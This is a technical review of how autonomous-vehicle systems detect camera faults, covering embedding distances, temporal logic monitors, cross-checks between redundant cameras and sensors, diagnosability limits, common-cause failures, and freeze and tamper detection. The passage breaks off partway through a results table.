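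In practice, encoders are only partly robust to such changes. Liu and colleagues tested six CLIP and DINOv2 models with nine kinds of alteration, including fog, defocus, noise and changes in brightness, and found that the embeddings often shifted considerably. The size of the shift roughly predicted how much accuracy fell in tasks that used the embeddings. But *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that one image-mixing method caused some of the largest shifts without a correspondingly high number of failed searches.

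Encoders also differ widely in their sensitivity to blur. *Provenance of AI-Generated Images* (2025) tested five encoders by using cosine similarity to match blurred pictures with their originals. At 80% blur, the most sensitive encoder, ResNet-50, found the right original only 24.67% of the time. This sensitivity is a weakness in image search, but a monitor could use it to detect blur.

### Tests on degraded driving images

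There is little direct evidence on how well cosine distance detects camera faults. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They averaged the embeddings of the training images and computed each new image's cosine similarity to that average, rather than comparing it with another camera's image or an earlier frame. This requires one comparison per image, however large the training set is.

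The table gives the AUROC for four of their encoders. DINO is a predecessor of DINOv2. Grounding DINO is an object detector, but they used only its image encoder. The lens flare, the raindrops and the fog in the first two columns are synthetic.

| Encoder | Light fog | Dense fog | Lens flare | Raindrops on lens | Real fog | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
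| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

None of these encoders did best in every condition. With thresholds set to flag 5% of healthy images, Grounding DINO flagged 98% of the images with raindrops on the lens, while DINOv2 flagged only 9% of the images with light fog, hardly better than chance. A team would need to test an encoder on the faults they expect, because a good reputation in other tasks is weak evidence that it will detect those faults.

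How well an encoder reveals a fault depends on how far the fault moves the embedding compared with the normal variation between healthy images, so an encoder whose embeddings move more is not necessarily better for monitoring. Liu and colleagues found that embeddings from CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder moved less than those from its ResNet-50 encoder under every alteration they tried, including fog. Yet in tests by Keser and colleagues, ViT-B/16 was better at detecting dense fog (0.92 against 0.85) and raindrops (0.90 against 0.76).

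A single average also describes healthy driving only crudely. Keser and colleagues got better results in many conditions with a normalising flow, a model that learns the full distribution of the training embeddings. With Grounding DINO and the same 5% false-positive rate, recall for lens flare rose from 49% with cosine similarity to 95% with the flow, and recall for dense fog rose from 62% to 100%. With CLIP's ResNet-50, however, cosine similarity was slightly better at night.

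Embeddings also take far more computation than histograms. On a data-centre graphics card, Keser and colleagues processed about 64 full-resolution images a second with CLIP's ResNet-50, but only 16 with Grounding DINO's Swin-B. The slower encoder, if shared between six cameras, would check each one fewer than three times a second. Keser and colleagues suggest using smaller images or checking only every few frames.

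There is even less evidence on using cosine distance to compare redundant cameras. Zhou, Chen and Sha (2025), in *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving*, computed cosine similarity between the overlapping parts of neighbouring camera images to find redundant training data, but they did not test any faults. Similarity was high for some of their example pairs and low for others, so a low score between two cameras does not by itself indicate a failure.

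A high similarity score does not rule out degraded images, either. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Bao and colleagues that CLIP embeddings move closer together as image corruption gets worse. Fog that affects two cameras at once may therefore make their embeddings more alike.

### Sharing a network with the perception system

A monitor can save computation by taking its embeddings from the perception network's own early layers (often called the backbone), but then the monitor and the detector share any weakness in those layers. If dirt hides most of a pedestrian and the backbone produces almost the same features as for an empty road, the detector misses the pedestrian and the monitor measures a distance close to zero.

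Software faults before the backbone can have a similar effect. If a bug swaps the red and blue channels in every image, it alters the current frame and a recent reference in the same way, so their embeddings still match even though the detector receives the wrong colours.

Keser and colleagues tested several methods that rely on the monitored network, which in this case labels every pixel of a road scene. One method measured how far an image's features were from their nearest neighbours in the training data. Its AUROC was 0.57 for dense fog and 0.42 for raindrops on the lens. Simple cosine similarity with a separate network, CLIP ResNet-50, scored 0.85 and 0.76. Another method, which used the road-scene network's gradients, scored 0.98 and 0.99, so that network did contain evidence of the fog and raindrops that the feature distance didn't expose.

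A separate encoder reduces the risk of shared failure but does not remove it, because two networks trained on similar blurred and recoloured images may learn to ignore the same faults.

### Embedding Temporal Logic

Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) extends embedding distances from single frames to rules about sequences of frames. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) introduces ETL for monitoring what robots do, such as whether an arm has picked up an object. The paper does not test ETL on camera faults, but its method for building and calibrating rules could apply to them.

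An engineer starts with one or more target images that show a condition, such as an empty gripper. An encoder turns them into a set of target embeddings $Z$. For the current embedding $z_t$, the monitor computes the distance to the nearest target and checks it against a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{g\in Z} d(z_t,g)\le\varepsilon.$$

This true-or-false test is called a predicate. ETL combines predicates with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One example rule requires the gripper to always look empty, with a distance threshold of 0.409. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, then 0.403, then 0.427. Only the fourth frame breaks the rule, because the robot has grasped the object.

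Kapoor and colleagues recommend cosine distance for encoders that learn by comparing examples, such as CLIP, and Euclidean distance for encoders that learn to reconstruct images. They offer two ways to set the threshold, one of which is to try every distance in a labelled calibration set as the threshold and keep the one with the highest F1 score.

The other, a form of conformal calibration, puts recall first. For each calibration run, it finds the largest distance at which the condition was still true. It then sorts these values from smallest to largest and, for $n$ runs and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, picks the value in position

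$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil.$$

With 40 runs and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 37th smallest value. If future runs resemble the calibration runs, there is at least a 90% chance that the predicate will recognise every frame where the condition is true in a new run.

In a simulated driving task, the first method had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.83 in detecting when the car had reached a goal. Conformal calibration raised recall to 0.93 but lowered precision to 0.79. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, ETL's F1 score averaged 0.817 with the first method and 0.789 with conformal thresholds. Two other embedding-based monitors averaged 0.790 and 0.751. On the hardest task, sorting coloured blocks, ETL scored 0.593 with the first method.

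The real-world test used cosine distance on recordings of robot arms. Across five tasks, ETL had a mean F1 score of 0.813, while a small vision-language model (Qwen2-VL-2B) that answered questions about the frames scored 0.390. In a separate test of grasping and releasing objects, the monitor flagged every frame that followed a release, but only 16% of the frames it flagged did follow one, because an open gripper looks much the same before it picks something up as after it lets go.

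An ETL rule for a camera could require the image to stay within a certain distance of a clean reference. The conformal guarantee would then cover healthy frames, since those should be close to the reference. It would limit false alarms, but would not guarantee that the monitor catches a blocked or blurred lens. To guarantee recall, engineers would need reference images of the faults themselves, and the guarantee would apply only to faults similar to those in the calibration recordings.

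## Comparing redundant cameras

Before a monitor can compare two cameras, it has to remove the differences that are normal between their images, so that a fault stands out from what remains. The full process has six steps:

1. Pair frames from the same moment.
2. Correct the distortion from each lens.
3. Align the area that both cameras cover.
4. Match the exposure.
5. Compare the images, for example with histogram correlation or cosine distance.
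6. Decide whether the difference justifies an alarm and, if possible, which camera is at fault.

Small errors in the first four steps can cause large differences in the fifth. The examples below assume two forward-facing cameras 0.3 m apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels (the distance from lens to sensor, measured in pixel widths).

### Synchronising and aligning the images

NVIDIA's *Safety Core Guide*, part of the documentation for a safety system that works with warehouse cameras, requires synchronised streams in any dual-camera setup. Timing matters even more on a vehicle, because the whole image moves. Suppose the cameras record 30 frames per second and the monitor pairs one camera's frame with the other camera's next frame, 33 ms later. A vehicle turning at 20 degrees per second rotates 0.66 degrees (0.0115 radians) in that time. Near the centre of the image, the scene shifts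 by about 12 pixels, which is the focal length times this angle.

A shared electronic trigger prevents most of this error. Without one, the closest pair of frames can be up to 17 ms apart. Even with a trigger, if one camera exposes for 10 ms and the other for 2 ms, and both start together, the midpoints of their exposures are 4 ms apart. This adds about 1.4 pixels of error in the same turn.

Matching timestamps don't prove that the images are current. If a frozen camera attaches new timestamps to an old image, the pairing step will accept it. The old image will also match the other camera's image while the vehicle is stopped at a red light, but half a second into a turn at 20 degrees per second, the two will be offset by about 175 pixels.

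The next step corrects the lenses, which bend straight lines, especially towards the edges of a wide-angle image. Engineers measure this distortion in advance, usually by photographing a checkerboard, and the software uses the measurements to move each pixel to where an ideal lens would have put it. A further correction, called rectification, makes every point in the scene appear on the same row of both images. What remains is a sideways shift, known as disparity or parallax:

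$$d=\frac{fB}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the cameras (the baseline) and $Z$ is the distance to the object. The table compares this shift with the effects of timing and mounting errors.

| Source of the difference | Shift |
|---|---|
| Parallax, object 100 m away | 3 pixels |
| Parallax, object 10 m away | 30 pixels |
| Parallax, object 2 m away | 150 pixels |
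| 33 ms timing error, turning at 20° per second | 12 pixels |
| 33 ms timing error, driving straight at 20 m/s, object 10 m ahead and 2 m to the side | 14 pixels |
| One camera knocked sideways by 0.1° | 2 pixels |

Because parallax depends on distance, no single shift aligns the two images everywhere. Moving one image by 15 pixels aligns objects 20 m away, but objects 10 m away remain misaligned by 15 pixels and objects 100 m away by 12 pixels.

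Stereo matching estimates a separate disparity for each pixel by searching the same row of the other image for the most similar patch. This is a drawback for a monitor, because the search can find a passable match for a damaged patch and so understate the damage. The share of pixels with no reliable match may be a better warning sign. It rises when mud covers one lens, but also when the cameras face a blank wall.

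### Areas that only one camera can see

Alignment cannot remove differences caused by occlusion, where a near object hides part of the scene. Suppose a post 20 cm wide stands 2 m in front of the cameras. In each image it hides a 2 m wide strip of the background 20 m away, but the centres of the two strips are 2.7 m apart, so they don't overlap. A pedestrian standing in one of these strips could be completely hidden from one camera and in full view of the other.

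Close objects also reduce the area that the cameras share. At 1 m, the disparity is 300 pixels, so almost a quarter of a 1,280-pixel-wide image has no counterpart in the other. A van that pulls up very close can therefore cause a large disagreement between two healthy cameras, and the monitor may need to ignore the affected cells until the van moves away.

The shared area is much smaller when the cameras face different directions, as they do in the ring around many self-driving cars. Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*, located these areas in two public driving datasets to find duplicate labels in training data. They scored how completely each camera captured an object, since the edge of one image may cut off an object that is whole in the next. In a dataset from cars with nine cameras, they removed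 between 4.1% and 8.6% of the labels as redundant. They did not test camera faults, but a monitor that compares cameras can also only use the areas they share. On a car with only one forward-facing camera, mud in the middle of the front image may lie outside every shared area.

### Matching exposure

Each camera normally sets its exposure from its own image. If a low sun is just inside the left camera's view and just outside the right camera's, the left camera may darken its entire picture. The monitor can correct this by scaling one image until the shared areas have the same average brightness.

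That correction would also hide an iris stuck half closed, so the monitor should check the size of the correction against the cameras' settings. If the left camera exposes for 10 ms and the right one for 5 ms, with everything else equal, the raw values from the right sensor should be about half as large. If they are only a quarter as large, the settings don't account for the remaining factor of two, and dirt or a stuck iris is a plausible cause. This calculation needs raw sensor values because the image signal processor doesn't preserve brightness ratios.

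Engineers could avoid the mismatch by letting one camera set the exposure for both. But if dirt or glare causes that camera to set the wrong exposure, the error will spoil both images in the same way, and the comparison will not detect it.

### Comparing what remains

The comparison in step 5 has to tolerate any remaining misalignment. Pixel-by-pixel cosine distance tolerates very little. Movement within a cell doesn't affect its histogram, but movement across the cell's edges does. If the cells are 160 pixels wide, a 30-pixel shift replaces about a fifth of a cell's contents, and a 150-pixel shift replaces nearly all of them.

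For a forward-facing pair, this makes cells near the horizon more reliable than those at the bottom of the image, where the road is close. A single threshold for every cell would be too strict at the bottom or too lenient at the horizon. Engineers can instead set each cell's threshold from how much it differs between the two images while both cameras are working. They would need to repeat this for each pair of cameras and after moving a camera.

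### Identifying the faulty camera

When two cameras disagree, neither cosine distance nor histogram correlation shows which one is at fault, because both measures give the same score whether A is compared with B or B with A. A monitor needs other evidence to identify the faulty camera.

Some of that evidence can come from checking each camera separately. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes software that marks a camera as invalid when its connection fails or too many pieces of its video stream go missing, and as valid again once the stream and picture quality recover. If two cameras disagree just after one loses part of its stream, that camera is most likely the faulty one. The software also briefly marks every stream as invalid at start-up, before any frames arrive, so a rule that combines these signals has to ignore the initial invalid signal.

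A third camera allows a vote. If camera A disagrees with both B and C, while B and C agree, A is probably faulty. If all three disagree, at least two are probably faulty, and comparison alone can't identify which, if any, still works.

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, give a general limit. They adapt a theory that computer scientists have developed since the late 1960s for processors that test each other. A system is $\kappa$-diagnosable if the test results always reveal exactly which units are faulty, as long as no more than $\kappa$ of them are. For $n$ units, this requires

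$$\kappa\le\frac{n-1}{2}.$$

Since $\kappa$ is a whole number, it is 0 for two cameras, 1 for three or four, and 2 for five. The tests must also meet two conditions. At least $\kappa$ other units must test each unit, and the tests must be spread widely enough across the group. For three cameras and one fault, the second condition requires only that every camera test at least one other. Comparing all three pairs satisfies both conditions.

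The theorem assumes that a healthy unit always tests others correctly, while a faulty one may produce any result. The first assumption fails in real image comparisons whenever a post or a nearby van makes two healthy cameras disagree. The limit is therefore the best that comparisons alone can guarantee, and a real system may do worse. An earlier paper with the same title, *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), identifies the central difficulty as units that are wrong but consistent with each other. If B and C have the same fault, a vote among three cameras will wrongly identify A as faulty.

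*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) extends the approach to unreliable tests. One of its methods finds the smallest set of faults that would explain the results. This method can't tell which of two disagreeing cameras is faulty, because "A is faulty" and "B is faulty" are equally small explanations. Another method also uses the probability that each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, which it learns from data. Knowing how often each camera fails can also help identify the faulty one. If A's lens gets dirty three times as often as B's, and the two cameras are otherwise alike, A is responsible for about 75% of the disagreements that dirt causes.

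Sometimes a system can respond safely without knowing which unit is wrong. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposes two independent detection channels for driverless freight trains. If either channel reports an obstacle, the train treats it as real, and if their distance estimates differ, the train uses the shorter one. Suppose each channel misses 1% of obstacles and reports a false one on 1% of clear stretches. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.01% of obstacles, but false reports rise to about 2% of clear stretches. An unnecessary stop is usually less harmful for a train than for a car on a motorway.

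### Failures that cameras share

Such calculations depend heavily on independence. Suppose each of two cameras has a 1 in 10,000 chance of delivering a useless image at any given moment. If their failures are independent, the chance that both images are useless is 1 in 100 million. But if 10% of each camera's failures come from a cause that affects both, the chance is

$$0.1\times10^{-4}+(0.9\times10^{-4})^2\approx1.0\times10^{-5},$$

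or about 1 in 100,000, which is 1,000 times higher. The shared causes account for more than 99.9% of it. Even if only 1% of failures were shared, the chance would be about 1 in a million. A third camera does not help if the shared cause affects it too.

These common-cause failures are also the ones a comparison is least likely to detect. Two cameras in fog may agree better than they do on a clear day, when nearby objects show strong parallax. Frost on a shared windscreen can obscure both views, and a faulty software update can damage both streams. Engineers can mount the cameras further apart, or use separate power supplies and different camera models, but fog can still affect both cameras.

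Kirchner (2026) notes in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* that the car-safety standard ISO 26262 requires redundant subsystems to be free from common-cause failures. Kirchner proposes a neural network with a separate encoder for each type of sensor and argues that this separation parallels the requirement. The separation may confine a fault to one encoder, but it offers less protection when the sensors fail together. The parallel is a design argument and is not supported by a measured failure rate.

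*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a self-driving car on a motorway to quantify how dependable voting is. In one design, three complete driving systems, from sensors to steering commands, send their outputs to a voter. The outputs are never exactly equal, so the voter accepts two that are similar. If no two are similar, the car attempts an emergency stop. The main danger is a "bad majority", in which two faulty systems produce the same unsafe command and outvote the healthy one.

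Drago and colleagues varied the share of common-cause failures from 5% to 20%, and this barely changed how often the car ended in a safe or an unsafe state. A likely reason this differs from the calculation above is that systems which fail together in the model seldom produce the same wrong command. Two cameras in the same fog do produce similar images, so the result gives little reason to discount common-cause failures in cameras.

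Their results on unnecessary disagreement are more relevant. When healthy systems failed to reach a majority about once in 10,000 hours, the voting design had the shortest operating life of all the designs. It also had the lowest safety during the operating periods they modelled, because its emergency stops sometimes failed. When the rate was once in a million hours, it was among the most reliable. Even an image check with a false-positive rate of 0.001 would raise dozens of false alarms an hour, too many for each one to stop the car. The failure rates in the model are preliminary estimates, but no plausible correction to them would close this gap.

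### Comparing detections instead of images

A runtime check can also compare the neural network's outputs for images from two cameras. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) used this idea in an early system for finding cars that an object detector had missed. They ran the same detector on both images from a stereo camera. For each car detected in the right image, they used the disparity to move its outline to the corresponding position in the left image. If no detection there overlapped it by at least half, the system recorded a possible miss.

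Not every possible miss was real, so a classifier judged each one from 11 properties, including its size, position and confidence. The tests used three detectors on street scenes from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. Treating every disagreement as a miss gave an average precision of 0.54 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The classifier raised this to between 0.77 and 0.88, although it was trained only on images from a video game.

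A temporal method flags a probable miss when the detector found a car in earlier frames and then lost it. On KITTI, with the most accurate detector, this method flagged 1,335 probable misses and the stereo method flagged 1,509. Only 493 were flagged by both, so the two methods are worth combining. Neither can find a car that the detector never detects, and the stereo method also works poorly on small objects because their disparity is hard to measure.

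The most useful finding for a camera monitor is that two nearly identical images from working cameras often led to different detections. A disagreement between detections is therefore weak evidence of a camera fault. Agreement isn't strong evidence that the cameras are working either, since the system may detect no objects in either of two fogged images.

SAFEXPLAIN, a European research project on AI for cars, trains and spacecraft, also uses redundancy in this later stage. In *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), Caro, Brando and Abella propose running a detector two or three times on slightly altered copies of one image, for example with a little random noise added. Traditional redundant computers compare their results bit by bit. Here, correct results may differ slightly, so the method compares their meaning and might accept two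 outlines of the same pedestrian with different confidence values. This can expose computer hardware faults and unstable detections. But every copy comes from the same camera, so mud on the lens appears in all of them and the results may still agree.

The project has also built monitoring into larger demonstrations. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a spacecraft-docking demonstration whose software checks for sensor faults and gradual drift. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) runs in a driving simulator and includes a component that monitors perception quality. The examples that come with the project's software, which the project calls "toy" examples, show how the parts fit together but do not establish how many camera faults a comparison would catch.

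### Adding a different kind of sensor

Lidar and radar are useful alongside a camera because they fail for different reasons. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness and wrong exposure don't affect it. But thick fog can weaken the laser signal as well as the camera image, so lidar and the camera are not fully independent.

To compare a camera with lidar, a monitor has to use something that both sensors provide, usually a list of objects, because it can't compute a histogram correlation between an image and a set of distances. Lidar can also improve the comparison between cameras. If it measures an object at 20 m, the disparity should be 15 pixels, and the monitor can calculate this without matching two images that may be damaged.

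Antonante, Spivak and Carlone tested cross-checks between sensors by running a monitor called PerSyS on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. PerSyS compared the lists of objects that Apollo detected from camera, lidar and radar data, as well as the combined list that Apollo made from all three. A check failed if an object in one list was missing from another sensor's list but should have been in that sensor's field of view. A mismatch in the car's own lane counted as critical.

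In half of the 40 test drives, an overturned truck blocked the lane. Apollo failed to detect it in 70% of those cases and crashed 14 times. Antonante and colleagues report that PerSyS would have prevented nearly all the crashes, with an average warning of about four seconds. Its critical alarms were 100% correct in clear daylight and 91.5% correct in rain, when Apollo sometimes mistook wet road for an obstacle. These percentages and the false-alarm percentages add up to 100 in every condition, so they appear to measure the share of alarms that were justified, not the share of faults that PerSyS caught.

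Ferreira and colleagues state that backup sensors cannot solve the problem of familiar objects in unfamiliar positions, such as an overturned truck. That is probably right for a second camera, since two clear images of the truck would agree and a detector could miss it in both. However, PerSyS caught such misses by comparing the camera's results with those of other types of sensor.

PerSyS could identify one fault from the four object lists, and up to two when it linked two consecutive sets of lists. However, it counts each output separately, so a single camera that is wrong both times reaches that limit. In a separate test with false GPS readings, PerSyS detected every fault. It never identified the faulty parts using data from a single moment, but did so 46% of the time using data from two.

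Two cameras can outvote a lidar even when both cameras are wrong. In fog, both may miss a stopped car that the lidar detects, and a simple majority would reject the lidar. One way to avoid this is to count all the cameras as a single channel. Electronics360 describes a similar Mobileye design, with one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar, each of which builds its own model of the surroundings. This prevents the cameras from outvoting the other sensors, but a disagreement between two channels again doesn't show which one is wrong.

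## Comparing successive frames and stored references

A monitor can also compare a camera's image with earlier images from the same camera. This avoids parallax and makes it clear which camera an alarm refers to. But scenes change over time, so the comparison must allow for the amount of change expected.

### Too much change, or too little

A simple measure of change is the mean absolute difference between successive frames. For images with $P$ pixels, where $I_t(p)$ is the brightness of pixel $p$ in frame $t$, it is

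$$D_t=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\lvert I_t(p)-I_{t-1}(p)\rvert.$$

While a vehicle drives, $D_t$ should stay within a range. A value above the range suggests a corrupted frame or a suddenly covered camera, and a value below it suggests a frozen frame. The check needs both limits because a frozen frame passes any ordinary similarity test. Two copies of one image have a histogram correlation of 1 and a cosine distance of 0.

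Harmless events can cross either limit. Driving out of a tunnel might brighten every pixel by 60 grey levels. Losing the lower half of a frame with a mean brightness of 110 causes a smaller change, about 55 levels on average across the frame if the missing half turns black. The camera in a parked car facing a wall produces nearly the same image repeatedly, so the difference between frames can fall below the lower limit.

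Camera images freeze in ordinary cars. Insurance Journal's *Nearly 7M Cars Have Unfixed Backup Camera Recalls* (2026) reports that nearly 7 million vehicles on US roads have unfixed backup camera recalls, for problems that include frozen images, blank screens and intermittent failures. These cameras show images to the driver, and the total covers every kind of problem, so we can't use it to estimate how often camera inputs to perception systems freeze.

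### Telling a freeze from a parked vehicle

Sensor noise usually separates the two. Even when nothing moves, each pixel's value varies slightly from frame to frame. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and is independent between frames, the expected difference is

$$D_t=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx1.13\,\sigma.$$

If $\sigma$ is one grey level, a parked camera gives a $D_t$ of about 1.13, which varies very little because it is averaged over hundreds of thousands of pixels. An exact copy gives 0, so a lower limit of 0.5 would easily separate the two cases.

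The margin shrinks when software removes the noise. The image signal processor smooths out some of it, and video compression often records a block as unchanged instead of encoding it again, so a working camera can deliver identical frames of a still scene. Completely black or white pixels may also show no noise, because their values are already at the end of the scale. Conversely, when a picture freezes before a compression step, the encoder may render each copy slightly differently, so $D_t$ is small but not zero.

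*A Novel No-reference Video Quality Metric for Evaluating Temporal Jerkiness* (2014) calls a search for zero differences between successive frames naive and recommends a small non-zero threshold. The freeze detector it used was accurate on one collection of test videos but had trouble finding freezes in two videos of mostly slow, smooth motion from another collection.

Software can also find exact copies by computing a short signature from each frame and comparing signatures. Texas Instruments (2023) describes this for camera mirror systems, which replace a car's mirrors with cameras and displays. The software copies the displayed frame back into memory and computes a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a number that almost always changes when the data changes. With a 32-bit CRC, two different frames match by chance about once in 4.3 billion comparisons. A camera running nonstop at 30 frames per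 second would have one false match every four and a half years on average, and requiring two matches in a row would practically eliminate them. Comparing each signature with the last few dozen, not just the previous one, would also catch a faulty buffer that replays several old frames in rotation.

Computing a signature for every frame takes processing time, though. In *TDA3MV identification of captured consecutive frames with having the same CRC*, a thread on a Texas Instruments support forum, Milan rejected the idea for that reason. The camera link already carried CRCs, but each covered only one packet, typically a single line of the image. Milan chose instead to check the frame number that the image sensor sends with each frame. The same number in two consecutive frames indicates a fault.

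Camera links are starting to include counters like this. MIPI Alliance's *CSE adds functional safety to automotive image sensor data streams* describes an extension to a common camera link that includes a 32-bit CRC to detect transmission errors and a frame counter to detect lost or duplicated frames. MIPI Alliance's *How MASS Embeds Functional Safety Guided By the Requirements of ISO 26262* (2021) also lists a timeout, which detects when messages stop.

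A frame counter distinguishes a parked car from a frozen feed even when the pixels are identical, because a working camera keeps incrementing it. It misses freezes in parts of the pipeline it doesn't cover. For example, if the software checks the frame number on arrival and then gives the network an old image from a stuck buffer, every number will be correct. Timestamps have the same weakness, and if the receiving computer assigns them, an old image also gets a new timestamp.

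Checks on frame counters can also raise false alarms. In tests by Peri and Wool, one such check raised an alarm after the network lost a packet. It also raised one when the camera restarted and its frame numbers no longer followed on from the previous ones, which would happen after any ordinary restart. A genuine duplicate frame doesn't prove that a camera is broken either. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* describes a simulator that repeats frames, including their timestamps, to hold its output at 30 frames per second. The repeated frames broke a neural network that combines several camera views.

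The safest approach is to use the pixels and the counter together, with the vehicle's speed as a third piece of evidence. Tests that use exact copies as synthetic freezes can overstate how well such a check works, because a signature check will catch every copy but may still miss a real freeze that has gone through an encoder. The fault-injection software of Possenti and colleagues creates its freezes this way, though it also labels every frame in each burst of faults, which is convenient for measuring how long an alarm takes.

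### How far back to look

A freeze shows up in the most recent frames. For dirt, covers and blur, the choice of reference matters more.

Suppose a monitor tracks only average brightness, at ten frames per second, and raises an alarm when the brightness differs from the reference by more than 20 grey levels. The table shows how long the alarm lasts when a hand suddenly covers the lens and darkens the image by 60 levels, when mud darkens it by the same amount over an hour, and when someone harmlessly brightens it by 60 levels by turning on the lights in a depot.

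| Reference | Hand over lens | Slow mud | Lights turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous frame | 1 frame | No alarm | 1 frame |
| Average of the last 12 frames | 8 frames | No alarm | 8 frames |
| Average of the last 12 accepted frames | Until the hand moves away | No alarm | Until the lights go off |
| Fixed average from installation | Until the hand moves away | Starts after 20 minutes | Until the lights go off |

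The mud changes each frame by less than 0.002 levels, so a comparison with the previous frame cannot detect it. The sliding window of 12 frames does little better, and it also stops detecting the hand while the hand is still there. Each covered frame that enters the window moves the average 5 levels towards the covered image, so after eight frames the gap between them is down to 20 levels and the alarm stops.

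A clean reference prevents this by leaving out frames that raised an alarm, but it can become outdated. If a bag covers the lens from noon until dusk, the reference still describes noon when the bag comes off, and healthy evening images may fail the comparison. The depot lights cause the same problem, because the monitor rejects every brighter frame and so never adds one to the reference. The monitor needs another way to update the reference, such as having a person confirm that the camera is fine.

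A clean reference made of recent frames still misses slow mud, because the average follows it. For a steady change of $r$ levels per frame and a window of $N$ frames, the current frame differs from the average by

$$\frac{r(N+1)}{2}.$$

With $N=12$, this exceeds 20 only if the image changes by more than about 3 levels per frame. A cover that took longer than two seconds to darken the image by 60 levels would not trigger the alarm. Of the four references, only the fixed average detects the mud, so it makes sense to keep a fixed average alongside a recent clean reference.

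### A detector built on a clean reference

Ma and colleagues designed their camera-tamper detector for fixed surveillance cameras and based it on a clean window of 12 frames. It checks for covers that wipe out the detail in the image and for abrupt changes of scene. The detector is a state machine, so its response to a frame depends on what came before, such as whether an alarm is already in progress.

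For each frame, the detector mainly computes the mean brightness $\mu_t$, sampled from every fourth column, and a gradient $g_t$. The gradient is the average brightness difference between neighbouring pixels and measures how much fine detail the image contains. Their averages over the clean window are $\mu^\star$ and $g^\star$. While first filling the window, the detector excludes frames with a mean brightness below 15, in case something is already covering the lens.

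After that, it processes each frame in this order:

1. Compute $\mu_t$ and $g_t$.
2. If brightness has jumped sharply, start a period in which scene-change alarms are off.
3. Test for a scene change.
4. If there is none, test for a cover.
5. Compare the brightness with that of the last accepted frame and the clean window, as a backup test for a scene change.
6. If no test has detected tampering, add the frame to the clean window.

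The cover test requires a loss of detail together with a moderate change in brightness:

$$g_t<0.45\,g^\star,\qquad 20<\lvert\mu_t-\mu^\star\rvert\le45,\qquad 60\le\mu_t\le120.$$

If a frame meets all these conditions, the detector checks it against a coarse 32 × 32 grid of brightness values. When nearly the whole grid has changed but most of it still contains detail, a change in lighting is the likely cause, so the detector drops the alarm.

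The main scene-change test requires a jump of more than 80 levels from the previous frame. It also requires the gradient to fall by at least a fifth of its reference value, so a cut to a more detailed scene doesn't count as a scene change. One gate can block the result when the camera reports a switch between day and night mode, and another can block it during the period after a sharp jump in step 2.

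These gates created a problem because two thresholds apply to the same jump in brightness. Suppose a jump of more than 80 levels indicates a scene change, while a jump of more than 60 turns off scene-change alarms for a few seconds. The detector checks whether to turn off the alarms (step 2) before it tests for a scene change (step 3), so every jump above 80 turns off the alarm it should have raised. The main scene-change test can then never raise an alarm, although each threshold looks reasonable on its own.

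Ma and colleagues prevent this with a rule. If $\theta_{\text{chg}}$ is the scene-change threshold, $\theta_{\text{rapid}}$ the threshold that turns alarms off and $T_{\text{sup}}$ the length of time they stay off, the settings must satisfy

$$T_{\text{sup}}=0\quad\text{or}\quad\theta_{\text{rapid}}>\theta_{\text{chg}}.$$

The rule allows an alarm but doesn't guarantee one. With thresholds of 80 and 120, a jump of 100 can raise an alarm, but a jump of 150 still can't. The main experiment used $T_{\text{sup}} = 0$, which avoided the issue.

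The detector groups successive alarms into an episode, which ends with the first clean frame, and can send one notification per episode. An operator then gets one message about a covered lens instead of ten every second, although a cover that flaps in the wind could start a new episode each time it lifts and falls back.

The published conditions set no lower limit on change between frames. The detector therefore accepts a frozen frame, because it has the same brightness and gradient as the healthy frame it copies. After 12 such frames, the clean window contains only copies of the same image.

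The other gap is that the detector can accept completely black frames as clean. If a scene with a mean brightness of 70 goes black, the shift is too large for the cover test, which has an upper limit of 45, and too small for either scene-change test, since both need more than 80. Running the start-up check for dark frames continuously would close this gap but cause false alarms on dark nights.

### Results on synthetic faults

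For the main test, Ma and colleagues took ten short clips from each of eight videos and made five versions of every clip. Two versions contained faults that the detector is meant to catch: a nearly uniform cover, and a switch to a different video with a large change in brightness. Two others were healthy, one unaltered and one with a sudden change in lighting. These four versions make up the 320 in-scope sequences. Ma and colleagues compared the state machine with five simpler checks, each with one fixed threshold.

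| Check | Recall | False-positive rate | Covers flagged | Scene switches flagged | Lighting steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in mean brightness | 0.331 | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.663 | 0.038 |
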